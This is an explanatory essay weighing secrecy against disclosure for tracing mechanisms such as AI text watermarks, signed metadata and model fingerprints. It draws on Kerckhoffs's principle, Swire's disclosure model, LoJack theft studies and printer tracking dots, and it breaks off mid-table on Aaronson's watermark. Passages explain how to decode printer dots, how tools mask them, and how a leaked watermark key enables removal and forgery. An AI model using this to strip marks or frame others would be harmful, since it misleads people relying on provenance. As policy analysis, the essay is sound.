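# Should Mechanisms for Tracing AI Outputs and Model Copies Be Secret or Public?

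## What can be kept secret in a tracing mechanism

A tracing mechanism is any device that lets someone establish where an AI output, a copy of an AI model or a computation came from. AI companies build these mechanisms, governments have begun to require some of them, and both must decide how much to tell the public about them. Older tracing mechanisms include both public and secret ones. Central banks put a watermark in their banknotes and tell everyone to look for it by holding the note up to the light, and the watermark is useful only because shopkeepers know about it. Makers of colour laser printers had their machines print a code of tiny yellow dots on pages, and for years told buyers nothing about it. The code was useful largely because the people printing the pages were unaware of it. The maker of an AI tracing mechanism can publish some parts and withhold others, so the choice between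 secrecy and disclosure depends on the part.

Several kinds of mechanism are in use or under development. A watermark is a signal built into the content itself, such as a statistical pattern in word choices, that a detector can find. Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. It states which tool made the file and has a digital signature that exposes later changes. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a dataset's author places in it so that AI developers can filter the dataset out of their training data and others can detect when they failed to. A model fingerprint is a distinctive behaviour or property that lets an owner recognise a copy of a model. Attestation is a signed statement that hardware, such as an AI chip, produces about its identity, software or location.

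A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws the next token from those probabilities. A text watermark biases these draws in a pattern determined by a key, a secret value that is in practice a long random number. A digital signature uses a matched pair of keys, a private key that the signer keeps and a public key that the signer gives to everyone. The signer's software combines the private key with a file to compute a short code, and anyone can use the public key to check that the code fits the file. The check fails if even one character of the file changes, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a code that passes.

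### The five parts

A developer or a government can make a separate decision about each of these:

- The existence of the mechanism, meaning the plain fact that an output, a model or a chip carries a mark.
- The method, meaning the procedure that puts the mark in and the procedure that finds it.
- The key, which determines the particular pattern of a watermark or produces a signature.
- The detector, meaning the software or service that tests whether a mark is present.
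- The payload, meaning the information that the mark carries. It can be as little as "made by this model" or as much as the number of a user's account or device.

A company can also partially disclose any part of the mechanism. It may announce that it marks some of its outputs without saying which. It may let only journalists use its detector, or publish the format of the payload but keep secret the list that links account numbers to names.

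The parts cannot always be kept secret independently of one another. Releasing a detector reveals that there is something to detect. If the same key creates and detects a mark, the detector software must contain that key, so anyone who takes the software apart can also create marks. A company can still let outsiders use such a detector by running it on its own servers and returning only the result. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the key that checks a signature cannot create one.

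### Removal, forgery and false accusation

Two of the failures that designers of tracing mechanisms worry about are removal and forgery. Removal means changing marked content so that the detector no longer finds the mark. A student who asks a second model to reword a generated essay may remove a watermark without knowing it was there. Forgery, or spoofing, means putting a provider's mark on content that the provider's model did not produce. Someone could write instructions for a crime, add a company's watermark, and present the text as proof that the company's model is dangerous.

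A false accusation means blaming someone for content because of a wrong result. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that a detector reports as marked, and even a low rate can hurt many people. At 1 percent, a university that checks 10,000 essays its students wrote themselves will flag about 100 of them. Forgery can also lead to false accusations, because if a payload names a user, anyone who can forge the mark can frame that user.

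Secrecy affects forgery, removal, and false accusation differently. A secret key is the main barrier to forgery but a weaker barrier to removal, because rewording a text or cropping an image requires no key. Secrecy can harm people who are falsely accused, since a student who wants to contest a result needs to know how the detector works, how often it errs, and what result it gives when someone else runs it.

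### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers' rule about what to keep secret dates from 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs included it among his requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened it to "The enemy knows the system" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Designers may still keep their method secret, but they should assume it will eventually get out through a leak, a captured machine or patient study.

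*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a method. First, a defender can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage, whereas methods are hard to vary. Second, if a computer picks the key at random, the defender can calculate how much work guessing it would take, but nobody can calculate how long an adversary will need to guess a method. The post adds that armies hide methods mainly when they have no alternative. For example, a troopship cannot cross the ocean in encrypted form, so its route has to be secret.

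The principle is a strong reason not to use a hidden code without a key, because anyone who works out the method can read every mark made with it. It supports using a watermark with a published method and a secret key. The analogy with encryption is imperfect, though. A company whose watermark key leaks can switch to a new one for future outputs, but its old outputs will still circulate with the old mark. If the company's detector keeps accepting the old key, it will also accept forgeries made with that key, and if it stops, it can no longer recognise the company's earlier outputs.

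### When disclosure helps security

Kerckhoffs's principle grew into a slogan among programmers, "no security through obscurity". Soldiers have an opposing slogan, "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to work out when each is right. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them what to fix and alerting more of them to the problem. The two answers together give four cases, which Swire named after the settings where each is typical.

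| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Secrecy is better in the military case, and publication is better in the open source case. When disclosure would greatly help both attackers and defenders, the natural course is to tell only friendly defenders, if there is a way to reach them alone.

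How much attackers gain depends on the kind of attack. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft on the same problem, uses the example of a leaf-covered pit in a garden path with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but it will not stop someone who has seen it and survived, or that person's friends. Hiding a defence is therefore less useful the more often attackers can try, the more they learn from each attempt, and the more easily they can share what they learn. It becomes more useful again if the defender can change the defence between attempts, for example by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random, because what attackers learned earlier no longer helps them.

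Secrecy usually protects software poorly. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which lead to a trap that permanently freezes the program. A hacker with a single copy has an eleven in twelve chance of losing it on the first attempt. With many copies, the hacker can keep trying until one way in works, and then tell everyone else about it. Swire concludes that firewalls, mass-market programs and encryption need to be strong enough to withstand attackers who know how they work.

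Surveillance is the large exception. Unlike a pit, which a trespasser discovers by falling in, a hidden camera can film him repeatedly without his finding out. The camera stays secret as long as the defender never visibly acts on the footage. This was a serious constraint in wartime. After deciphering the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, British intelligence went to great trouble to make the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government, so that Germany would not suspect its codes were broken. The owner of a hidden mark in AI outputs would face the same constraint. They could use the mark to find people, but producing it in court or in the press would put the secret at risk.

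How much attackers can learn about removing a mark from an AI output depends mostly on whether they can run the detector. Producing and editing text costs almost nothing, so they can try as often as they like. If they can run the detector, they can test each edited version and learn from the result. Otherwise, they may never find out whether they succeeded. Defenders also differ in how easily they can change the mechanism. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change the watermark key overnight, but one that has released a model for download, or sold a chip with the mechanism built in, has no sure way to change the copies already in other people's hands.

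Swire's model ranks its factors as high or low without putting numbers on them, and its results are only as good as those rankings. The security specialist Adam Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that the amount attackers learn from each attempt is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who guess too low make bad decisions because they assume attackers will need weeks to figure something out. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard, and maintained only that surveillance is the clear case for secrecy. The objection has some force for tracing mechanisms, since a company that keeps its method secret cannot easily know how many people have already worked it out. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which applies this kind of analysis to publishing AI research, reports a related finding by Shapiro and Siegel that the effect of a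 disclosure depends on how likely attackers are to have the knowledge already and on whether the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

Even so, a modest case for obscurity remains. The network security experts Swire interviewed for the 2001 draft told him that knowledge of new attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow someone else's instructions and get stuck when a step fails. Most people who want to strip a mark from a generated essay are probably in that position, so a secret that would delay an expert only briefly may hold up many others, at least until an expert packages the attack as a tool.

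Swire's draft counts accountability as a benefit of openness separate from security, because outsiders who can see how a system works can check whether its owner obeys the law. He argues that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to do the same. This matters for surveillance, where Swire thought secrecy helped security but openness could still be justified on other grounds. Barry Fitzgerald replied that advocates of open software mostly demand disclosure about things that people have received and use, and don't object when an organisation keeps its purely internal systems private. Swire (2004) responded to him with respect in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*. By Fitzgerald's standard, a mark inside a document that someone owns calls for more disclosure than a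 log on a company's server.

### Deterring and catching

Tracing can catch offenders and deter them, but these purposes require different degrees of secrecy. A mechanism is more likely to survive long enough to catch an offender if the offender does not know where it is. It can deter offenders only if they know about it beforehand, so a mechanism whose existence is secret can catch people but cannot deter them. LoJack, a tracking device for stolen cars, shows how partial disclosure can serve both purposes.

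LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards. An installer hides it in one of many places in a car, where it stays silent until the owner reports a theft. In the American system, the police then switch it on remotely and follow the signal. The company was open about the product, but cars that have it carry no sticker. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, explains that LoJack sells the recovery of stolen cars, and a thief who knew that a car had the device might try to defeat it. In the terms used above, the mechanism's existence and method were public, but whether a particular car had a transmitter, and where, stayed secret. The hiding place works rather like a key, since it differs from car to car and a thief who finds one transmitter learns little about where the next one is.

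LoJack came to Massachusetts in 1986, to South Florida in 1988 and to three more markets in 1990, and by the end of 1994 it served twelve. This gradual spread allowed Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, to examine how theft rates changed where the device was present. A transmitter does nothing to make its own car less likely to be stolen, because a thief cannot tell that it is there. Any fall in theft therefore benefits all car owners in the area, whether they bought the device or not. Ayres and Levitt found a sharp fall in central cities, a more modest one in the rest of the state, and no appreciable change in other crimes. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the study by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the main figures:

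- Police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars with LoJack, against roughly 60 percent of stolen cars overall, and the average loss per theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000.
- The arrest rate for thefts of equipped cars was three times as high.
- Every three transmitters in a central city prevented about one theft a year.
- Theft rates fell by 50 percent in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35 percent in Newark and by almost 20 percent in the Los Angeles area.

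Other causes may have contributed to the total declines in the three cities, so the estimate of one theft prevented for every three transmitters is the better measure of the device's effect. Ayres and Levitt estimate that the social benefit of an additional unit is up to 15 times its cost in high-crime areas. Buyers received less than a tenth of that benefit, so too few people bought one.

These are large effects for a device that only about 2 percent of cars carried. Gonzalez-Navarro's working paper contains a simple model that helps to explain them. Let *B* be what a thief earns for delivering a car, *J* the cost to the thief of going to jail, *C* the effort of stealing the car and *p* the chance of failure. The thief steals when

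*B*(1 − *p*) − *Jp* ≥ *C*,

which is the same as saying that *p* is no greater than (*B* − *C*)/(*B* + *J*). If thieves cannot tell which cars have a transmitter, the few that do raise *p* a little for every car. A little may not stop someone who steals once. It matters much more to a chop shop, a business that takes stolen cars apart for resale, because the risk accumulates. If 2 percent of cars carry a transmitter, a shop that takes in 50 cars a year has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, of receiving at least one. In Los Angeles alone LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops. A mark on a small share of AI outputs could work the same way against somebody who runs a large disinformation campaign, and would do little about a single essay.

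In Mexico thieves did know which cars to avoid. Ford fitted LoJack free of charge to certain new models in four states, beginning with the Windstar in Jalisco in 2001, and its dealers advertised this in the local media. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) compared thefts before and after LoJack was introduced, using Mexican insurance companies' reports from 1999 to 2004, broken down by state, model and year of sale. The risk of theft for the equipped cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without LoJack, offsetting 18 percent of the reduction. The study found no clear sign of a shift to other models, which suggests that thieves were often filling orders for parts of a particular car.

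Publicizing which cars had the device thus protected those cars well. It left some other owners worse off, but total thefts still fell. An AI company that announces a watermark while its competitors use none is in much the same position as Ford, but its users can switch to an unmarked model far more easily than the trade in stolen Windstars could move to another state.

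## Printer tracking dots, a code hidden from the public

The makers of colour laser printers and copiers disclosed far less about their yellow dots than LoJack's maker did about its transmitters. Their machines have printed the dots in a repeating pattern on colour pages since the mid-1980s. The pattern encodes the machine's serial number and, on some models, the date and time of printing, so the police can trace a page to a printer and often to its buyer. Most buyers could not have heard of the dots before press reports in 2004 and 2005. An AI company could hide a user's account number in a text in much the same way, and there are about forty years of the printer code's use to examine.

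### How manufacturers and central banks arranged it

Xerox and Canon developed the first codes when colour copiers had become good enough to reproduce banknotes. In *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents* (Tuohey, 2004), Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, says that several countries were uneasy about letting Xerox sell the machines there, so the company devised a code in its own laboratories to reassure them. He adds that the US government supported the work throughout and sent people to visit the labs.

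Accounts differ on how much governments pressured manufacturers to add the codes. Anzuoni writes in *Tracing Paper* that Japan was the first government to require traceable codes. Weinstein (1999) relies on a Xerox anti-counterfeiting expert in *IDs in Color Copies* and describes Japanese manufacturers acting early to avoid restrictions on their products. Weinstein found no US law that required the codes, but manufacturers clearly expected Congress to pass one if they omitted the codes. The early methods could be crude, and at least one American manufacturer etched a serial number into the underside of the glass where people placed their originals.

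In January 1993, the central banks of the G-10 group of rich countries, together with European banknote printers and Australia, set up a committee called Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2). In July 1995 its chairman, Armand (1995), wrote to Alan Greenspan, the head of the US Federal Reserve, about its progress. Most of the letter and its attached summary concern two systems for making copiers refuse to copy money. One relied on a printed mark that the copier would recognise, the other on special fibres in the paper. Armand mentioned only briefly that a third system, for tracing the copier used to make a counterfeit, was "already operational".

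The summary credits the tracing system to the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), whose members then made all the world's colour copiers, and describes their work as voluntary. It also says the central banks were considering laws to keep out copiers without adequate protection against counterfeiting, which gave an industry that depended on exports good reason to volunteer. Neither the letter nor the summary mentions the privacy of people who would use the machines for anything other than counterfeiting.

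By 1997 the association had decoding software, called Bitmap, and wanted the governments using it to share the cost. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997), which prints US banknotes, forwarded the association's draft terms to the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. Each country would pay 500,000 yen, then about $4,000, for a licence. Only a central bank or national police headquarters could order the software, and the association would check the buyer's identity through SSG-2 or an embassy before sending a floppy disk. A named custodian in each country would have to promise to keep a register of copies so that the software would not reach criminals.

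These rules were careful about protecting the software but offered much less protection to printer owners. The stated purpose is to support criminal investigations of counterfeits, but the draft doesn't require a court order, set a penalty for tracing other kinds of page, or include a procedure for telling the owner afterwards.

An investigator would scan a suspect note and run Bitmap on the image. The draft rules describe software that identifies the specific machine, but *Tracking dots in printers*, a history pieced together from released government documents, concludes that Bitmap identified only the manufacturer, whose designated contact person then looked up the machine. Some companies were slower to respond than others. Delegates from 21 countries met in Stockholm in June 1998, and the minutes, which the Bank for International Settlements (1998) circulated, include a reminder to report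 any trouble in getting information from individual manufacturers. Tracing takes up only a few lines of the minutes, and delegates spent far more time on a new digital watermark for banknotes.

*Tracking dots in printers* found no public debate about the system and no evidence that elected officials had weighed its advantages against its dangers. Most of what is known about the system comes from documents released later or made available by EU bodies, so there may have been private discussions whose records were never released.

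Xerox also published the method. In December 1998, three of its inventors applied for a patent on a better way of making the dots visible. The resulting patent, *Method and apparatus for detecting photocopier tracking signatures* (Knox, Fan and Schneider, 2003), describes a repeating pattern of yellow dots that can encode a copier's manufacturer, model and serial number. According to the patent, yellow is preferable because most people see it poorly, and a blue filter and a magnifier will often reveal the dots. For yellowish backgrounds, the inventors proposed scanning the page, subtracting the green part of the image from the blue part and stretching the contrast of the result. Anyone who read the patent could therefore learn how the tracing worked, but copier buyers usually heard nothing about it.

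### Reading a DocuColor grid

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, worked out the code used by Xerox's DocuColor line in 2005. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, these machines print a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows. The grid measures about half an inch by one inch and repeats across the page, so a scrap of paper may be enough to read the code.

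A dot counts as 1 and an empty position counts as 0. From the second row down, the rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Adding the values of the rows that have a dot in a given column gives a number from 0 to 127.

The top row and the leftmost column help a reader catch mistakes. The printer adds a dot at the top of a column if the rest of the column has an even number of dots, so every column ends up with an odd number. The leftmost column does the same for every row except the top one. If a speck of dirt makes a reader miss one dot, one row and one column will appear to have an even number of dots, and the missing dot is where they cross.

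In its first paper on the subject, EFF printed a grid that it could not yet read. It came from a DocuColor 12 in a FedEx Kinko's copy shop on Sacramento Street in San Francisco. The column assignments in the script that EFF released later, EFF's *DocuColor pattern interpretation* (2005), make it possible to decode it:

| Column | Rows with a dot | Dot in top row? | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
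| 2 | 32, 16, 2 | No | 50 | Minute |
| 5 | 8, 4 | Yes | 12 | Hour |
| 6 | 16, 4, 1 | No | 21 | Day |
| 7 | 4, 2 | Yes | 6 | Month |
| 8 | 4, 1 | Yes | 5 | Year |
| 11 | 32, 16, 8, 1 | Yes | 57 | Serial number, last two digits |
| 12 | 16, 8, 4 | No | 28 | Serial number |
| 13 | 4, 1 | Yes | 05 | Serial number |
| 14 | 16, 4, 1 | No | 21 | Serial number, first two digits |

The time was 12:50 on 21 June 2005. The serial number, read backwards from column 14 to column 11, is 21052857. Some models use only six digits and leave out column 14, which would make the number 052857. Columns 3, 4 and 9 hold zeros, column 10 has a dot in all seven rows, and EFF did not know what column 15 meant.

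All the checks work out. In the row worth 64, for example, columns 10 and 15 have dots. Two is even, so the printer added a third dot in column 1.

If the printer were in somebody's home, the serial number might be all an investigator needed. Here it leads only to a copy shop, so the time is more useful, because the shop may have a receipt or camera footage from 12:50. That works only if someone set the printer's clock correctly, which Xerox knew its customers often failed to do.

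The code has no key. EFF had worried that the manufacturer might have encrypted the values, but *Sleuths Crack Tracking Code Discovered in Color Printers* (Musgrove, 2005) reports that an intern deciphered them in about a week, after EFF had spent months gathering samples. The same solution worked for every machine that used that layout. The parity dots catch reading errors but don't prevent forgery, since anybody who knows the layout can compute a valid grid for somebody else's serial number. Kerckhoffs's principle is an argument against this kind of hidden code. Once the code was deciphered, its makers had no easy way to change the machines already in offices and copy shops.

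### How the public found out

Information about the codes had been leaking out for years. Weinstein's 1999 report began with a Kinko's worker who refused to make a colour copy of a driving licence for a customer, saying that a hidden ID could trace the copy to the shop. People outside the industry often took the story for an urban legend, but the codes were common knowledge inside it, and the *Wall Street Journal* had mentioned them. Weinstein's contact at Xerox confirmed that the codes were real and said that the company received about two requests a week from within the United States to decode one. Xerox required a court order, except from certain government agencies.

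The dots drew wider attention in October 2004, when the Dutch journalist Wilbert de Vries reported that railway police were using them to find a gang that forged train tickets. Tuohey's article appeared a month later, with instructions for seeing the dots using a blue light and a magnifying glass. Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the Secret Service, assured Tuohey that the government took information from the codes only in criminal cases. John Morris, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, replied that such an assurance meant little without a statute, and that consumers should at least be notified.

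EFF asked its supporters to print test sheets and send them in, and announced the results in October 2005 in *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. Decoding the dots gave outsiders their first chance to check what Xerox had said about them. In 1999 Weinstein's contact said that Xerox had dropped date and time stamps, at least temporarily, but EFF found both on DocuColor pages. The contact also said that only Xerox could read the codes, but by 2005, according to EFF, the company was indicating that only the Secret Service could. Neither statement fits well with the software that central banks had been receiving since the 1990s. Some of these discrepancies may reflect policy changes or differences between models, but outsiders would not have noticed them without the decoded grid.

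The Secret Service and Xerox confirmed the codes when the *Washington Post* asked about EFF's announcement. Customers had already received some notice in technical documents. The slides of a talk, *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), quote German documentation for the DocuColor 5252, which attributes the printer's marking system to demands from numerous governments. *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, notes that the other manufacturers had not explained exactly how the tracking worked or how much information it conveyed, and that no law stopped them from letting customers opt out.

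The number of printers that print a tracking code is still uncertain. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* covers tests of well over a hundred models. Nearly all the Canon, Epson and Ricoh machines printed yellow dots, and none of the Oki or Samsung machines did. EFF stressed that a negative result showed only that its testers had seen no dots. In 2015 it added that government documents suggested a secret agreement covering all major manufacturers, but said it did not know whether this was correct. In 2017 it warned that all recent colour laser printers probably print some kind of tracking code, including those on the list without visible dots. Assuming so is a sensible precaution for someone whose safety depends on anonymity, but the warning is weak evidence about any particular printer because it rests on documents about a suspected agreement, not on marks that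 anybody found.

Satu Hassi, a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission about the tracking in November 2007. Anzuoni quotes the justice commissioner's 2008 answer that the tracking "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights", specifically the right to privacy and private life. The commissioner did not find that a company or police force had broken the law.

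In 2018, thirteen years after EFF's decoding, researchers at the Technical University of Dresden examined more than a thousand pages from over a hundred printers and identified four grid patterns across 18 manufacturers. Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* (2018) reported that they had released DEDA, free software that reads the known patterns and helps users mask them. The printer itself adds the tracking dots, so a computer cannot leave them out of a document. DEDA instead adds more yellow dots, which print over the code and make it unreadable.

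Anzuoni, who runs a small press in New York, tried DEDA on pages from two Xerox printers. It could not decode either page, although ultraviolet light had shown dots on one of them. The manufacturer may have changed its code, or the researchers may never have seen that version. Two pages are too few to judge the tool by, but they show that a whistleblower who masks a known pattern can't be sure the page has no other tracking dots.

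### The Reality Winner case

In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), used a printer at her office to print a classified report on Russian hacking, then mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. On 30 May The Intercept asked the NSA to verify the document and sent it scans of the pages that preserved the yellow dots. The Justice Department announced Winner's arrest on 5 June, a few hours after The Intercept published its article. Many commentators concluded that investigators had used the dots to identify her.

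The FBI's affidavit gives a different account of how investigators identified Winner. The NSA noticed that the pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. It checked its records and found that six people had printed the report. A search of their desk computers found email contact with The Intercept only on Winner's. The affidavit doesn't mention tracking dots, and Anzuoni found no mention of them in the Justice Department's or FBI's statements about the arrest.

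The dots could have revealed the date, the time and the printer's serial number. Investigators could have matched these to a single job in the NSA's print records, even if nobody had emailed The Intercept, and they may have done so without mentioning it. But the agency could list the six people who had printed the report without using the dots, and the email evidence narrowed the list to one. If The Intercept had retyped the document, it would have withheld the dots and the creases, but the NSA would still have had its print records.

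The dots would matter much more for a page printed outside such an office. At home or in a small organisation, there may be no other record linking a document to a machine.

### The civil liberties objections

EFF's main concern was anonymous political speech. People have long printed unsigned pamphlets, and EFF argued that the dots let a government identify a printer's owner without getting a warrant, going before a judge or notifying the person concerned. Its lawyer Lee Tien recalled samizdat, the underground literature of the Soviet Union. Its technologist Seth Schoen compared the dots to a Soviet programme that kept typewriter samples so that officials could trace such texts. FindLaw's *printers and privacy*, a legal commentary published after the dots were decoded, likened the laser printer to a modern printing press.

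EFF also pointed out that no law limited what anyone could do with the information. The Secret Service could pass its knowledge to foreign governments, and a private party who learned the code could use it too. EFF separately objected to how the system came about, because an agency that could arrange this with a whole industry and keep quiet about it for a decade or more might have done the same with other devices. The dots met with hardly any public opposition because so few people knew about them. In the same period, there was fierce public opposition to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government announced in 1993 with a built-in means of access for itself.

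A defender of the dots can reply to these objections that the dots identify a machine, not an author, that the United States has no register of printer owners, and that black-and-white copies from Xerox machines had no code. Crean told EFF that Xerox's security staff considered each request individually and identified machines only in cases of suspected counterfeit currency. EFF found this only somewhat comforting, because Xerox could change its practice at any time and nobody outside the company could check. Weinstein thought the exemption for black-and-white copies would matter less as colour machines became cheap enough for ordinary homes, which they now are.

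### What secrecy gained and what it cost

For about twenty years, secrecy kept most people who forged money on colour copiers from knowing that the machines marked the copies. That ought to have helped the police catch some of them, but there is little public evidence that it did. Armand told Greenspan that tracing considerably increased the likelihood of catching counterfeiters, and the manufacturers' association wrote in 1997 that its software had proved effective. Neither gave figures, and the association was asking for money at the time. The US letter from the same year describes use of the software as limited. Eight years later, the *Washington Post* could not establish whether the dots had ever led to an arrest. Police did use the dots in the Dutch investigation, but judging how much the dots helped overall would require a count of the cases that police could not have solved without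 them.

The only figure for deterrence comes from Weinstein's contact at Xerox, who said the Secret Service had seen attempts at counterfeiting on colour copiers fall by around 30 percent. The fall came after word of the countermeasures had begun to circulate, so if they caused it, the deterrent was partial disclosure, not secrecy. The effect of the dots also can't be separated from that of other defences, such as copiers that spoiled an image with extra cyan toner when they detected a banknote.

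The drawbacks are better documented, particularly the spread to new purposes. The first widely noticed press report was already about train tickets. *Tracking dots in printers* describes the system's growth at Europol, the EU's police agency. In 2003 Europol got approval for a central Bitmap database that would include personal data on people and companies connected with a case. By 2007 Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros. Many of those documents may have been forged passports or permits, which most people would want the police to investigate. But the central banks had justified the system as a way to protect money, and no legislature had agreed to the wider use.

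None of these sources describes a confirmed case of a government using the dots to find a dissident or a pamphleteer, but police forces have published so little that this is only modest reassurance. The exposure angered privacy groups, but there are no surveys or sales figures to show whether customers lost trust.

The dots can still be useful now that the code is public. In 2025, collectors examined Pokémon cards that sellers had presented as prototypes from 1995 and 1996 and that a grading company had certified as authentic. Many of the cards had tracking dots that encoded dates in 2024. The collectors could expose these cards because the code was public. Newspapers had explained how to see the dots twenty years earlier, but whoever printed the cards either had never heard of the code or had not bothered to mask it.

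## Text watermarks with a published method and a secret key

Designers of text watermarks have followed Kerckhoffs's principle, unlike the makers of the printer dots, whose code had no key. The designers publish the procedure, often with proofs and sometimes with code, and keep the key secret. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have all announced watermarks of this kind. The designs differ in how strongly the key influences the model's choice of words, which affects both the quality of the text and how much someone without the key can learn about the watermark.

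### Replacing chance with a key

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns these logits into probabilities, which the model uses to draw the next token at random.

Sometimes the next word is almost certain. In *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka drew 10,000 times from an example distribution for the word after "The capital of Germany is" and got "Berlin" 9,997 times. But after "The weather today is cold and", "grey" and "overcast" may be about equally likely. A short description of the weather with seven such choices has 2⁷, or 128, acceptable versions, and chance decides which one the user sees.

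On a computer, this chance usually comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. To add a watermark, the provider's software derives the seed for each draw from the secret key and the last few tokens. Anyone with the key can later recompute the sequence, which looks random to everyone else.

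Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* explains detection with coin tosses. Someone who generates heads and tails from a seed can replay the sequence and compare it with a record of the tosses. A fair coin has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching twelve tosses in a row, so a match is good evidence that the tosses came from that seed. Similarly, a text detector recomputes the numbers for each position in a passage and measures how well the words fit them.

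The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. Another method would be to run the model on the passage and check whether it would have produced the same words, but Goedecke points out on his blog that this would take a lot of computing power and would flag people who happen to write like the model. People are much less likely to reproduce a watermark by accident.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that is simple enough to check by hand. In the version with a secret key, the software does the following for each token:

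1. It combines the key with the preceding token or tokens to get a seed.
2. It uses the seed to shuffle the vocabulary, then puts a fraction γ (gamma) of the tokens on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. It adds a fixed amount δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
4. It draws the next token as usual.

Adding δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by *e*², or about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, its probability rises from 50 to 88 percent. But if "Berlin" has a probability of 99.9 percent and is red while everything else is green, its probability only falls to 99.3 percent. The watermark therefore builds up where the model has several likely options, and it rarely changes facts.

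To test a text, the detector rebuilds the green list for each position and counts the green tokens. A person who writes without knowing the key should hit the green list about γ of the time. If *T* is the number of tokens and *G* the number of green ones, the test is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a surplus or shortfall due to chance.

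In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, about 100 would be green by chance. If 130 are green, the surplus is 30. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07, so *z* is about 4.2. Roughly one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score this high. The score rises with length, so the same 65 percent share of green tokens gives a *z* of 3 in a passage of 100 tokens and 6 in one of 400.

### What a reader can do without the key

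Someone who has read the paper and has the same 200 tokens knows the formula and γ, but cannot tell which tokens are green without the key. A guessed key colours the tokens at random, so about 100 come out green and *z* is near zero.

Trying every key would not work either. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and about one wrong key in 90,000 would also give this passage a score of 4.2 or more. Even with unlimited computing power, the searcher could not distinguish the real key from over 10³³ false matches. Identifying it would require a much longer marked text, and trying every key would still be infeasible in practice.

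Readers without the secret key can still run the whole scheme on a freely available model with their own key, measure how much the watermark harms the writing, and calculate how long a passage must be for a detection result to be meaningful.

They can also find mistakes in the test. The formula treats 200 tokens as 200 independent coin tosses, which is wrong for repetitive text. Suppose a person writes a ten-token slogan twenty times. If the list depends on the preceding token, each repetition gets the same colours. If seven of the ten tokens are green, a naive detector counts 140 green tokens and reports a *z* of about 5.7. But there were only ten independent tosses, and ten tosses give seven or more heads 17 percent of the time. A student accused on the basis of such a score could make this argument without the key. The usual remedy is to count each repeated context only once. *textGrain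 watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector scores only the first occurrence of each context.

With a leaked key, a reader could colour every token in any text. They could then run the detector themselves, see which words of a marked passage to replace, and write new text in green words that would pass as the company's. They would need nothing more from the company, since the method is already public. Bray (2026) writes in *Text Watermarking* that "all they have to keep secret is the PRNG seed", meaning the seed of the pseudorandom number generator.

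Green lists leak some information even when the key stays secret. The same preceding token always produces the same list, so a person who collects enough output may notice that certain words follow others more often than they would in unwatermarked text. The nudge also changes how often the model uses its less likely words. Both problems come from altering the probabilities, which some schemes avoid.

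### Aaronson's scheme

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised a text watermark at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, before the green-list paper appeared. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random draw that selects each token.

For each candidate token, the software computes a number *r* between 0 and 1 from the key and the preceding tokens. If the model gives the token a probability *p*, its result is *r*^(1/*p*), and the token with the highest result wins. Suppose the model offers three words after "The weather today is cold and":

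| Token | *p* | *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
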